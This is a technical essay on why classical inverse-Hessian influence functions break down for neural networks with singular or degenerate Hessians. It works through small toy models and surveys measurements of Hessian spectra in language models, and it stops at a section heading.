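# Why inverse-Hessian influence estimates fail on degenerate neural network losses, and the case for posterior covariances

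## The classical influence function and what its inverse Hessian assumes

An influence function estimates how a trained model's behavior would change if one of its training examples had counted slightly more. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to find the observations that most affected a regression. Machine learning researchers now use it to trace a neural network's predictions back to its training data, a task called training data attribution. The direct method is to change the data, retrain, and compare the two models. An influence function replaces the retraining with a formula that needs only the original trained model.

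The classical influence function multiplies two gradients by the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the training loss curves around the trained parameters. Statisticians working on small regressions could require that this inverse exist, but in deep networks it generally does not. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu et al., 2026) proposes replacing it with a covariance taken over many nearby parameter settings. Whether this is a good replacement depends on the inverse's role in the formula.

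A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and they form a vector w of length d. The loss ℓᵢ(w), such as squared error, measures how badly the model does on training example i. Training searches for parameters ŵ that make the total loss L(w) = ℓ₁(w) + … + ℓₙ(w) small. The gradient ∇L lists the slopes of L, one per parameter, which are all zero at a minimum.

The Hessian H is the d × d matrix of second derivatives of L, which describe how the slopes of L change as the parameters move. With one parameter, H is a single number, large for a narrow valley and small for a wide one. With many parameters, the curvature depends on the direction. H has d perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors, and it multiplies any vector along the jth one by a number, the eigenvalue λⱼ. This eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss in that direction. An observable φ(w) is any number computed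 from the parameters, usually the loss on a test example.

### From regression diagnostics to neural networks

Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated an estimator as a function of the data distribution and took its first derivative. The derivative describes how the estimate changes when the distribution gains a little mass at one point, and Hampel used it to study how robust different estimators are.

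Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, started from the practical question of how far the fitted coefficients of a linear regression move when one observation is deleted. He showed that the exact answer can be computed from the fit to the full data, without running the other n regressions. An observation can fit badly and still have little effect on the coefficients. In one of his examples, employment figures for 1947 to 1962, the year 1956 had the largest studentized residual (the misfit divided by its standard error), but 1951 moved the coefficients most.

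Later machine learning papers cite Cook and Weisberg's book-length treatment, *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982), for the general formula. Cook (1986) thought the link to Hampel's derivative might hinder more than help in diagnostics that reweight individual cases, because it relies on a function of the true underlying distribution. The derivation below avoids this problem because it only puts weights on the observed examples.

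Koh and Liang (2017) brought the method to deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Earlier statistical work had mostly dealt with datasets of a few dozen points. Koh and Liang applied the method to a model with 7,840 parameters trained on 55,000 images, and then to a small convolutional network, where they already had to modify the Hessian to make it usable.

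### Deriving the formula

Give each example a weight ωᵢ and write the training loss as

L(w, ω) = ω₁ℓ₁(w) + … + ωₙℓₙ(w).

Ordinary training sets every weight to one. A weight of zero removes the example, and a weight of two has the same effect as a duplicate. Let ŵ(ω) stand for the minimum under the weights ω. The gradient vanishes there:

ω₁∇ℓ₁(ŵ(ω)) + … + ωₙ∇ℓₙ(ŵ(ω)) = 0.

We next differentiate this condition, which requires ŵ(ω) to be a differentiable function of the weights. The implicit function theorem guarantees this if H is invertible at ŵ and the loss has continuous second derivatives. Under these conditions, for all weights close enough to one, exactly one solution lies near ŵ, and it varies smoothly with the weights. The derivation therefore already assumes an invertible H before its inverse appears in any formula.

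Now differentiate with respect to ωᵢ. This weight appears explicitly in front of ∇ℓᵢ, and it also acts on every term through ŵ(ω), so the product rule gives

∇ℓᵢ(ŵ) + H · ∂ŵ/∂ωᵢ = 0.

The extra pull of example i has to balance the slope that builds up in the rest of the loss as the parameters move away. Solving for the movement gives

∂ŵ/∂ωᵢ = −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ(ŵ),

and the chain rule carries it over to the observable:

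IF(i, φ) = −∇φ(ŵ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(ŵ).

When φ is a test loss, a positive value means that more weight on example i increases the test loss. Conventions differ between papers, which matters when comparing numbers. Koh and Liang average the loss over n examples, so deleting an example changes its weight by −1/n. We use the total loss here, so deletion changes the weight by −1. The predicted effect of deletion is −IF either way. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) omits the minus sign from the formula.

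Writing vⱼ for the eigenvectors of H (taken with length one) makes the role of the inverse visible:

IF(i, φ) = −Σⱼ (vⱼ·∇φ)(vⱼ·∇ℓᵢ) / λⱼ.

Each direction contributes in proportion to how strongly the example and the observable both depend on it, and in inverse proportion to the loss's curvature along it. Upweighting an example moves the parameters less along a steeply curved direction, where movement quickly raises the loss on the other examples, than along a gently curved one.

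Koh and Liang tested how much H⁻¹ matters with a logistic regression that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Without H⁻¹, every training 7 appeared to help on a test 7 and every training 1 appeared to hurt, because pixel values are never negative. With H⁻¹ included, many of the training 7s turned out to be harmful. Dropping the inverse and comparing raw gradients can therefore change the sign of an estimated influence, even in a very simple model.

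### What each assumption buys

The assumption easiest to overlook is that the loss is smooth. Koh and Liang trained a linear classifier with the hinge loss, which consists of two straight pieces joined at a kink. Its second derivative is zero on both pieces, however close an example is to the kink, and the influence estimates were considerably larger than the true effects. When they kept the trained weights but calculated influence with a slightly rounded hinge, the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual effects.

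The derivation also assumes that the trained parameters are a stationary point of L. If ∇L is not zero there, the equation being differentiated does not hold. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) point out in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that in practice people often stop training a network early. Retraining without an example then changes the parameters partly because the network has trained for longer, not only because the example is missing.

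We can speak of "the" retrained model because the minimum is isolated. However, the implicit function theorem guarantees only that there is one solution near ŵ. There may be other minima further away, and retraining from random starting values might reach one of them. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature in every direction stays above some positive constant, it has only one minimum, so the starting point of retraining does not matter.

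Invertibility means that no eigenvalue is zero, so the linear equation for ∂ŵ/∂ωᵢ has exactly one solution. Positive definiteness is stronger, requiring every eigenvalue to be positive. It ensures that ŵ is a minimum rather than a saddle point, and that the solution remains a minimum under small reweightings. It also allows an iterative solver to compute H⁻¹u using only products of H with vectors, because H⁻¹u is then the t that minimises ½tᵀHt − uᵀt. Each product takes about nd operations, whereas forming and inverting H takes on the order of nd² + d³.

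Some papers state this condition slightly imprecisely. Koh and Liang treat strict convexity and a positive definite Hessian as the same thing, and Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, infer the second from the first. But strict convexity doesn't guarantee a positive definite Hessian. For example, w⁴ is strictly convex and has a unique minimum at zero, where its second derivative is also zero. Bae and colleagues assume strong convexity, which is sufficient.

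The remaining assumption is that the perturbation is small. The formula is a derivative at ω = 1, so using it to predict a deletion requires extrapolating linearly to ω = 0.

### A regression with three points

Suppose we fit the one-parameter model y = wx to three data points, A = (1, 2), B = (2, 3) and C = (3, 2), using the loss ½(wx − y)². The Hessian is the sum of the squared inputs, 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. The sum of the products xy is also 14, so the fitted slope is ŵ = 14/14 = 1. Every assumption except the last holds exactly.

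At ŵ = 1 the gradients of the three losses are −1 for A, −2 for B and 3 for C. They sum to zero because ŵ minimizes the total loss. The influence of C on the slope is −3/14, or about −0.214, so giving C more weight lowers the slope. We can also use the loss on a test point (2, 1), ½(2w − 1)², as an observable. Its gradient at ŵ is 2, so the influence of C on this test loss is −6/14, or about −0.429.

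If the weight on C changes by Δ, the slope changes by exactly −3Δ/(14 + 9Δ), while the influence function predicts −3Δ/14. The error in the slope comes entirely from the 9Δ in the denominator, which is the curvature that reweighting C adds or removes.

| Weight on C | Slope change, predicted | Slope change, exact | Test loss change, predicted | Test loss change, exact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
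| 1.01 | −0.0021 | −0.0021 | −0.0043 | −0.0042 |
| 1.1 | −0.021 | −0.020 | −0.043 | −0.039 |
| 0.5 | +0.107 | +0.158 | +0.214 | +0.366 |
| 0 (deleted) | +0.214 | +0.600 | +0.429 | +1.920 |

For a one per cent change, the prediction is nearly perfect. For deletion, the prediction is too small by a factor of 2.8 for the slope and about 4.5 for the test loss, where the bend in φ adds a second error. Point C is an extreme case because it supplies 9 of the 14 units of curvature. Deleting A, which supplies one unit, changes the slope by −0.077; the predicted change was −0.071.

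Statisticians call the share of the curvature that a point supplies its leverage. Cook's exact deletion formula divides the linear prediction by one minus the leverage, which for C gives 0.214 / (1 − 9/14) = 0.600. The formula breaks down when the leverage reaches one, because the remaining data then no longer determine the coefficients. In a large dataset with a well-conditioned Hessian, individual leverages are small, so the linear prediction is close to the exact result.

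### Judging the estimates

The obvious test is leave-one-out retraining, which means removing one example, training again, and comparing the change in φ with −IF. Koh and Liang did this with logistic regression for each of the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on a misclassified test digit, and the predicted and actual changes matched closely. For their convolutional network, with 2,616 parameters and a damped Hessian, the correlation was 0.86 over the 100 most influential images.

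The network result is weaker evidence than it appears. The experiment used examples chosen for their large predicted effects, which are the easiest to detect, and restarted training from the already trained parameters, which keeps the new solution close to the old one. Bae and colleagues later found that influence estimates agreed well with leave-one-out retraining for logistic regression but poorly for multilayer networks.

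Leave-one-out retraining also costs one training run per example, and in a large dataset the effect of one example can disappear behind the randomness of training itself. Park and colleagues proposed to remove many examples at once. Their linear datamodeling score (LDS) starts from m random subsets S₁, …, Sₘ of the training data, each holding a fixed fraction α of it. They train a model on each subset and record φ. An attribution method gives every training example a score τᵢ, for instance IF(i, φ), and its prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores inside it:

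g(S) = Σ τᵢ over all i in S.

The score for one observable is then

LDS = ρ( [φ(ŵ(S₁)), …, φ(ŵ(Sₘ))], [g(S₁), …, g(Sₘ)] ),

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation: 1 if predictions and outcomes put the subsets in the same order, −1 if the order is reversed, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Researchers average this over many test examples. Park and colleagues put the number of retrained models needed at 100 to 500. Because training is random, the usual practice is to train several times on each subset and average the outcomes. The experiments in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) used 100 subsets and as many seeds for each as the budget allowed, since the scores of several methods, influence functions among them, rose with more seeds. A low LDS can thus be partly noise in the retrained models, and *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training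 Data Attribution* (2026) derives a correction for it.

LDS measures only how well the predictions rank the subsets. In the three-point regression, retraining on the three subsets of size two gives slopes of 1.6 for A and B, 0.92 for B and C, and 0.8 for A and C. The summed influences for these subsets are 3/14, −1/14 and −2/14, respectively. They rank the subsets in the same order as the slopes do, so the LDS for the slope is 1, even though the prediction for deleting C was wrong by a factor of 2.8. A high LDS therefore supports claims about which data matter more, but gives little information about the size of any effect.

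The LDS is demanding in another respect, because with α = 0.5 half of all example weights drop from one to zero, a far larger change than the derivation covers. The sum g(S) also assumes that the effects of separate examples add up. When they don't, even a good predictor can score badly. In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026), a model based on radial basis functions predicted subset outcomes directly with a rank correlation of 0.738, but the LDS of its individual scores on the same subsets was 0.386.

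## What a singular Hessian does to the formula, in two small models

Kreer and colleagues argue that influence functions break down for neural networks because the networks' Hessians are singular, meaning that at least one eigenvalue is zero and no inverse exists. Depending on the model, the response to reweighting may still have one definite value, which a small change to the formula recovers, or it may be infinite. Our own calculations for two models small enough to solve by hand show both outcomes.

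### Regular and singular models

The vocabulary comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models that break the assumptions of classical statistics. A model here is a family of distributions p(y|x, w), one for each setting of the parameters w. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) takes its definition from Watanabe's 2009 book. A model is regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite. Otherwise, it is singular.

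The Fisher information matrix averages products of the slopes of log p over the data:

I(w)ⱼₖ = E[ ∂ⱼ log p(y|x, w) · ∂ₖ log p(y|x, w) ].

For a direction u in parameter space, uᵀI(w)u is the average of (u·∇log p)². It is zero only if a small step along u leaves the log-probability of every data point unchanged to first order. When the loss is −log p, as with squared error under Gaussian noise, this means no example's loss gradient has a component along u.

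Watanabe also defines regularity using the Hessian, in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012). A case is regular if there is a single best parameter and the Hessian of the expected loss is positive definite there. If the model can reproduce the true distribution exactly (realisability), the Hessian and the Fisher matrix are equal at the best parameter. Otherwise they can differ.

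These definitions concern a whole model, or a model paired with a true distribution. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) also applies the terms to individual parameter settings, which is more useful here because an influence function depends only on the loss near the trained parameters. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) notes that in most models the parameters with a singular Fisher matrix have measure zero (a random draw almost never hits one), but that their effect is far from negligible. A single neuron, y = s·tanh(tx), shows why. Its Fisher matrix is invertible unless s or t is zero. But if the best prediction is zero everywhere, every best-fitting parameter has s = 0 or t = 0, so the Fisher matrix is singular at all of them.

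Networks of ReLU units, which output max(0, u) for an input u, are singular almost everywhere. If you multiply a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, the network's outputs don't change. Murfet and colleagues use this rescaling to prove that the Fisher matrix is degenerate whenever any hidden weight or bias is nonzero. In the realisable case, the Hessian of the expected loss is also degenerate at every true parameter.

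A similar argument works for the training loss wherever it is smooth. Rescaling turns one stationary point into another, so the gradient is zero along a curve of parameters. Its derivative along that curve, which is H times the curve's direction, is therefore also zero. Flatness has other sources too. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) finds structure in Hessian spectra that symmetries of the weights do not explain.

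### Model A: a level valley floor

Model A is a two-layer linear network with one weight per layer. It predicts y = abx, so only the product c = ab affects its predictions. The loss on example i is ½rᵢ², where rᵢ = yᵢ − cxᵢ is the residual. As a function of c, this loss has slope −rᵢxᵢ, and the total loss has curvature S, the sum of the squared inputs.

The product c changes at rate b when a moves and at rate a when b moves. With v = (b, a), the chain rule gives

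∇ℓᵢ = −rᵢxᵢ v.

Differentiating the total loss twice gives

H = S·vvᵀ + L′(c)·P,

where P is the matrix that swaps the two coordinates. At a minimum with the best value of c, L′(c) is zero and only S·vvᵀ remains. This matrix has rank one. Its eigenvalue along v is S(a² + b²), and its eigenvalue along the perpendicular direction (a, −b) is zero. Moving in that direction follows the curve ab = c, on which the predictions stay the same.

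So H has no inverse. But the inverse was only a means of solving H·t = −∇ℓᵢ for the parameter movement t, and in Model A this equation reads

S·v(v·t) = rᵢxᵢ v.

Any t with v·t = rᵢxᵢ/S solves it. Since v·t is the rate at which c changes, every solution gives

∂c/∂ωᵢ = rᵢxᵢ/S,

which is exactly the response of the one-parameter model y = cx.

The pseudo-inverse H⁺ inverts the nonzero eigenvalues of H and puts zero wherever the ordinary inverse would need 1/0. Of all the solutions, it gives the shortest, t = rᵢxᵢ v/(S|v|²). The earlier regression used the points (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 2), for which S = 14 and the best c is 1. If training on them ends at a = 2 and b = ½, the eigenvalues of H are 59.5 and 0. For the point (3, 2), the pseudo-inverse then gives a movement of −0.025 in a and −0.101 in b. Together these change c at a rate of −3/14, or about −0.214, the same value as for the regression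 with a single slope.

In general, the formula still gives a unique answer when H has a zero eigenvalue if two conditions hold. The example's gradient must have no component along the flat direction, or H·t = −∇ℓᵢ has no solution. The observable's gradient must have no component along it either, or different solutions give different answers. In Model A, when v is not zero, both conditions hold if the example's loss and the observable depend only on the model's predictions.

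The weight a on its own has no unique response. The equation fixes only b·∂a + a·∂b, so we can leave a unchanged and put all the movement into b, which gives 0 for a. The pseudo-inverse gives −0.025, and the ordinary inverse, which exists at parameters just short of the minimum, gives about −0.214. All three answers imply the same change in c. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) notes that, in general, when the optimum is not unique, H can be singular and there is no unique response function.

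The training algorithm determines which answer we get. Gradient descent in very small steps moves (a, b) only along v, which keeps a² − b² constant. Retraining from the same starting values therefore gives the same answer as the pseudo-inverse to first order. A different random start leads to a different a, and an optimiser that rescales the coordinates moves in another direction. For this reason, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) studies how reweighting changes the distribution of trained models rather than the position of one optimum.

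Even if nobody cares about a alone, a network can have directions that are flat for the training inputs but not for other inputs. Suppose a linear model has a second input that is zero in every training example. Its weight doesn't affect the training loss, but it matters for a test example in which that input is 1. The pseudo-inverse gives a response of zero for this weight, which is correct for plain gradient descent because it never moves the weight, but the training loss alone does not determine the answer. Large networks have many such directions. Arjevani recalls a counting argument for the Gauss-Newton matrix, a substitute for the Hessian built from first derivatives of the outputs. With one output per example, each example adds at most one to the rank, so the number of flat directions is at least the number of parameters minus the number of examples.

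An experiment on a larger version of Model A suggests that the formula can still be informative about predictions. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, write that degeneracy makes the classical influence function "theoretically ill-defined and practically unstable". They train a two-layer linear network to map objects, such as a dog or a pine, to their features. This is Model A with matrices in place of a and b. They derive the influence function analytically and compare it with the effect of retraining without the dog example. Both show similar patterns during training, including changes of sign. The curves agree in shape rather than exact size, but we would not expect this agreement if degeneracy had made the formula meaningless.

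Murfet and colleagues warn more strongly that it is never appropriate to divide by the determinant of the Hessian at a true parameter of a nontrivial ReLU network. They are criticizing the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior distribution over parameters with a Gaussian with covariance H⁻¹. When they tried it on the last two layers of small networks, it became numerically unstable because the Hessian was degenerate. This problem is separate from the one with influence functions. In Model A, the Gaussian spreads very far along a straight line in the direction (a, −b), but the valley floor is curved. One full step along that line goes from (2, ½) to (4, 0), and c drops from 1 to 0. An influence function is a derivative, so it involves only infinitesimal steps, for which the line and the curve agree.

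### Where two valleys cross

If the best fit is instead c = 0, the minima of Model A form a cross made up of the a-axis and the b-axis. At every point on the cross except the centre, v is nonzero and the pseudo-inverse works as before.

At a = b = 0, v, H and every example's gradient are zero, so the classical formula becomes 0/0. With the pseudo-inverse, the formula predicts no response, because the pseudo-inverse of a zero matrix is zero. Damping H also gives a prediction of zero, because the gradients in the numerator are still zero. But reweighting an example does change the best c, at the rate rᵢxᵢ/S. This rate depends only on the data, so it is the same at every point on the cross.

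The smallest dataset with this property has two points, (1, 1) and (1, −1). If the weight of (1, 1) rises to 1 + ε, the best value of the product ab becomes c = ε/(2 + ε), and the nearest minima have a = b = √c or a = b = −√c. For ε = 0.01, c is about 0.005 and a moves by about 0.071. For ε = 0.0001, c is about 0.00005 and a moves by about 0.0071. Making the perturbation a hundred times smaller makes the parameter change only ten times smaller. At ε = 0, the derivative of the parameters with respect to ε is infinite, while the derivative of their product is ½.

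The answer of zero is correct for a training run restarted exactly at the centre, which would not move because the centre is still a stationary point after the reweighting. But the centre is now a saddle point, with eigenvalues ε and −ε, so almost any small displacement sends the run towards one of the new minima.

Arbel and Mairal (2022), in *Non-Convex Bilevel Games with Critical Point Selection Maps*, study this event in general. They ask when the point that gradient descent reaches in the limit of small steps varies smoothly with the training objective. In one of their illustrations, a small change to the objective turns a minimum into a saddle point, and the solution that gradient descent reaches changes abruptly.

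They also give a condition under which implicit differentiation remains valid despite a singular Hessian H. Each data weighting can be paired with each of its stationary points. Near the pair of interest, the set of all such pairs must be a smooth surface whose dimension is the number of varied weights plus the number of zero eigenvalues of H.

Model A satisfies the condition away from the centre. With one weight varied and one zero eigenvalue, the set must have dimension two, and it does, because the solutions of ab = c(ω) form a surface. At the centre H has two zero eigenvalues, so the set would need dimension three. But the set there consists of a surface and a line, so the condition fails.

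Crossings like this also occur in models with nonlinear units. Yamada and Watanabe (2011), in *Statistical Learning Theory of Quasi-Regular Cases*, analyse y = ax² + b·tanh(cx) when the true output is zero plus noise. The true parameters have a = 0 and either b = 0 or c = 0, which gives two crossing lines. They prove that the expected errors of Bayesian prediction, which averages over a posterior, have the same leading term as in a regular model with two parameters. The result does not extend to maximum likelihood, which uses a single best-fitting parameter. An average over nearby parameters can therefore be well behaved at a point where the derivatives of the loss are uninformative.

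### Model B: an isolated minimum with no curvature

The loss of Model B is w⁴, to which reweighting adds a tilt εw. We can get this from two examples with losses ½w⁴ + w and ½w⁴ − w. Their gradients at zero are 1 and −1, and they cancel. Extra weight ε on the first example adds εw, along with a change to the quartic term that does not matter for small ε. Setting the derivative 4w³ + ε to zero gives the new minimum:

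w = −(ε/4)^(1/3).

A tilt of 0.004 moves the minimum to −0.1, and a tilt a thousand times smaller still moves it to −0.01. The derivative of the minimum's position with respect to the tilt ε is infinite at ε = 0. The classical formula gives −1/0 because the Hessian is zero at the minimum, so the failure is at least visible. The pseudo-inverse gives zero instead, which hides the infinite sensitivity.

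Even here, some observables respond at a finite rate. For example, w³ equals −ε/4 at the new minimum, so its derivative with respect to ε is −¼. The formula cannot recover this value because the gradient of w³ vanishes at zero, which is also why it fails for the product c at the centre of Model A.

Model B requires a coincidence, because its examples have nonzero gradients along a direction in which H is zero. This cannot happen for the expected loss in the realisable case, where the Hessian equals the Fisher matrix and gradients are zero along any direction in which the Fisher matrix is zero. For squared error on a fixed training set, H is the sum of the Gauss-Newton matrix and a term that contains the residuals. If the Gauss-Newton part is zero along a direction, no training prediction changes along it to first order, so every example's gradient is zero there. An infinite response like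 Model B's therefore requires positive Gauss-Newton curvature that the residual term cancels exactly.

A near-cancellation is more plausible. Adding 0.005w² to the loss gives the Hessian an eigenvalue of 0.01. All the classical derivation's assumptions then hold, and the derivative of the minimum is exactly −100.

| Tilt ε | Formula, −100ε | Exact minimum of w⁴ + 0.005w² + εw | Exact minimum of w⁴ + εw |
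| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.00001 | −0.001 | −0.001 | −0.014 |
| 0.001 | −0.1 | −0.050 | −0.063 |
| 0.1 | −10 | −0.290 | −0.292 |
| 1 | −100 | −0.629 | −0.630 |

The formula is accurate only for tilts far below 0.0005, and dividing the eigenvalue by 100 shrinks this range by a factor of 1,000. At a tilt of 1, the prediction is too large by a factor of about 160. The small eigenvalue makes the derivative finite but barely changes what happens under a perturbation of realistic size.

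Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, use a theorem that puts the two models in one framework. Near a minimum with a singular Hessian, and up to a constant, suitable coordinates split the loss into

L = ½(λ₁u₁² + … + λₖuₖ²) + g(z),

where g has no quadratic part. The pseudo-inverse deals with the coordinates u and ignores z. On an ordinary stretch of valley in Model A, g is zero. In Model B it is w⁴, and at the centre of Model A it is ½Sa²b². Elliott and Murfet add that the minima of a singular case form a set of positive dimension rather than an isolated point. Model B is a counterexample.

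### Which failures a pseudo-inverse repairs

A singular Hessian is harmless when the cause is an exact symmetry and the rest of the Hessian is well behaved. If a rescaling leaves the network's output unchanged for every possible input, then moving along the corresponding direction changes no prediction and no example's loss. The Hessian has no inverse, but the pseudo-inverse still gives the correct response of every prediction. For directions that are flat only on the training inputs, the pseudo-inverse's result also depends on the choice of optimiser and starting point.

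Tiny nonzero eigenvalues leave the formula well defined but very sensitive to small errors. Suppose H has eigenvalues 10 and 0.000001, and that the example and the observable both have gradient 1 along the steep direction. The influence from that direction is −0.1. Along the nearly flat direction, let the observable's gradient be 0.1 and the example's true gradient be zero. If rounding or sampling error turns that zero into 0.00001, the formula adds −0.1 × 0.00001/0.000001 = −1, which is ten times the true influence. A pseudo-inverse helps only if someone chooses a cutoff below which eigenvalues count as zero, and it still multiplies the contribution from a direction just above the cutoff by an enormous factor while dropping a direction just below it.

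Real training runs do not magnify gradients this much, because they end. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* derives, under simplifying assumptions, what replaces the factor 1/σ for an eigenvalue σ after K steps with learning rate η:

(1 − exp(−ηKσ))/σ.

This factor is close to 1/σ for large σ, but it approaches ηK instead of infinity as σ goes to zero. With η = 0.1 and K = 10,000 steps, the factor for the eigenvalue 0.000001 is about 1,000 rather than a million, and the spurious contribution falls from −1 to −0.001. Much of the trouble with tiny eigenvalues therefore comes from predicting the result of training forever.

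A Hessian with negative eigenvalues can still be invertible. The negative eigenvalues show that the parameters are not at a minimum, often because training stopped early, as Bae and colleagues note. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) proves that if H is invertible, the formula still has an exact meaning: it follows the unique nearby point at which the gradient keeps its original value. At a minimum that value is zero, which gives the classical result. If the original gradient is not zero, the gradient at the new point is not zero either, so retraining need not stop there.

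In Model A this has little effect on the influence estimate for c. With the three-point data and a = 2, the Hessian's smaller eigenvalue is −0.74 at b = 0.55, which overshoots the best fit, and +0.57 at b = 0.45. The plain inverse puts the influence of (3, 2) on c at −0.27 and −0.16 respectively, compared with −0.21 at the minimum.

A negative eigenvalue does more harm along a direction that affects the example's loss. If the eigenvalue is −2 and the example's gradient is 1, the formula predicts a movement of +½, which increases the loss on the upweighted example, whereas gradient descent would move the other way. A pseudo-inverse doesn't fix this error, because it only changes how zero eigenvalues are handled. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) cites Koh and Liang as having obtained good estimates despite negative eigenvalues, but their network experiment used a damped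 Hessian, so it does not test the plain inverse.

The classical formula fails at the remaining points, where g is not zero, such as the centre of Model A and the minimum of Model B. No choice of pseudo-inverse fixes this, because the response depends on information that H and the gradients at a single point do not contain.

Murfet and colleagues offer some evidence that such points occur in neural networks. They studied a ReLU network with five hidden units and 21 parameters, and a true function that uses all five units. The true parameters then form a smooth five-dimensional set. If the loss rose quadratically in the other 16 directions, the learning coefficient, Watanabe's measure of effective complexity, would be half of 16, or 8, but they estimated it at 0.56. They conclude that the loss near the true parameters does not behave like a quadratic form.

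The estimate relies on sampling, and the theory strictly requires a smoother loss than a ReLU network has, though a smooth near-copy of the network gave almost the same estimate. A more serious limitation is that the most degenerate true parameters determine the learning coefficient of the whole model, and training may well end somewhere less degenerate. We cannot tell from the eigenvalues of H whether this happened in a given network, because an exact symmetry and a quartic minimum both produce an eigenvalue of zero.

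## How degenerate the Hessians of trained networks are: measurements since 2016

A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so the first measurements used very small networks. From 2016 onwards, Levent Sagun and colleagues trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits and on points drawn from a few Gaussian distributions, and calculated the Hessian's eigenvalues directly. After training, most eigenvalues were close to zero, and a few positive ones were much larger than the rest. The number of these outliers roughly matched the number of classes.

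Arjevani has since worked out one of these cases exactly, a three-layer ReLU network with 18 parameters that separates two Gaussian clouds in the plane. At the minima that the optimiser Adam consistently reached, 12 of the 18 eigenvalues of the Hessian are zero.

### Estimating a spectrum without the matrix

For larger networks, researchers use stochastic Lanczos quadrature. Papyan (2018) and Ghorbani and colleagues, in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019), were among the first to apply it to image classifiers. It works as follows:

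1. Take a random vector of length one and multiply it by H. This costs about as much as a few gradient calculations and never requires H itself.
2. Multiply the result by H again, and continue for m steps, each time removing any component along the earlier vectors.
3. Within these m directions, H reduces to an m × m matrix whose only nonzero entries are on the diagonal and next to it. Find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of this small matrix.
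4. Let each of the m eigenvalues stand for a group of neighbouring eigenvalues of H. The squared first entry of its eigenvector estimates the group's share of the spectrum.

The number of steps limits how small an eigenvalue the method can resolve. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, give the rule of thumb that m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest. By this rule, 10 steps resolve eigenvalues down to about one hundredth of the largest, and 1,200 steps down to about one part in 1.4 million.

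The image classifiers showed the same bulk of eigenvalues near zero and the same outliers. Papyan explained the outliers by grouping the output gradients in the Gauss-Newton matrix by class. The k class means span at most k directions, and the gradients of a whole class add up along these, which produces large eigenvalues. The scatter around the means spreads over many more directions and produces much smaller eigenvalues.

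But Arjevani finds outlier eigenvalues in a regression problem with a single output, where their number grows with the number of inputs, so classes can't fully explain them.

### Language models

A language model is a classifier with one class per vocabulary token. Meterez and colleagues trained a transformer with 168 million parameters, including embeddings, on 3 billion tokens of web text with a vocabulary of 8,192. They ran 1,200 Lanczos steps on both the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix, then repeated this after rescaling each matrix by Adam's step sizes. Storing the Lanczos vectors for a single checkpoint took about 750 GB of memory across 16 GPUs.

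In the models trained with batches of 1 and 64 sequences, the spectrum has a head of roughly 8,192 large eigenvalues. Their eigenvectors lie mostly in the final layer, which turns the hidden state into a score for each token. This agrees with the older finding about classes. With batches of 1,024, the separate head disappears. Meterez and colleagues attribute this to Adam's rescaling.

Below the head, the eigenvalues decline steadily instead of collapsing to zero. The ith largest falls roughly as i^−0.96 for the Gauss-Newton matrix and as i^−0.65 for the Hessian. The tail has much the same shape for all three batch sizes, with or without the rescaling, and computing it on ten times more text made no significant difference.

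The comparison of tails covers the 100,000th to the 10-millionth largest eigenvalues, and most of the 168 million are smaller than these. If the Gauss-Newton power law continued to the end, the smallest eigenvalue would be about one fifteenth of the 10-millionth, and the matrix would be badly conditioned but not singular. Exact symmetries guarantee that some eigenvalues are zero, so the law must break down before the end, but the measurement doesn't show where.

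The influence formula also depends on how much of each gradient lies along the weakly curved directions. Meterez and colleagues measured (vᵢ·∇L)²/λᵢ at the end of training, after Adam's rescaling. Apart from the sign, this is the ith term of the classical formula, with the total gradient replacing both the example's gradient and the observable's gradient. This quantity falls only as i^−0.1 to i^−0.2 for the Gauss-Newton matrix and as i^−0.3 to i^−0.6 for the Hessian.

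With such slow decay, the sum keeps growing as we include more directions. If an exponent of 0.15 held throughout, the first 10 million directions would contribute only about 9% of the total. Gradients of single examples may be distributed differently, but we can't safely assume that the large eigenvalues determine an influence estimate.

Measurements on bigger models are much coarser. *HessFormer* (2025) estimates the spectrum of a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model but can't go beyond ten steps, because rounding errors then stop the vectors from being perpendicular and the method produces "ghost" copies of eigenvalues it has already found. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, also used ten steps for OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model. By the 1/m² rule, neither spectrum gives much information about eigenvalues below a hundredth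 of the largest.

Numerical precision is a further problem. Granziol and Juarev approximate Hv by moving the parameters a small step in each direction along v and subtracting the two gradients. For Pythia-160M, a small open language model, the spectrum had clear outliers with step sizes between 0.0001 and 0.001, but looked like that of a random matrix with steps of 0.00001 or 0.01. They estimate typical errors in Hv of about 0.00001 in single precision and 0.01 in the coarser bfloat16 format, so eigenvalues well below these sizes are hard to tell from zero.

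### Where the flat directions come from

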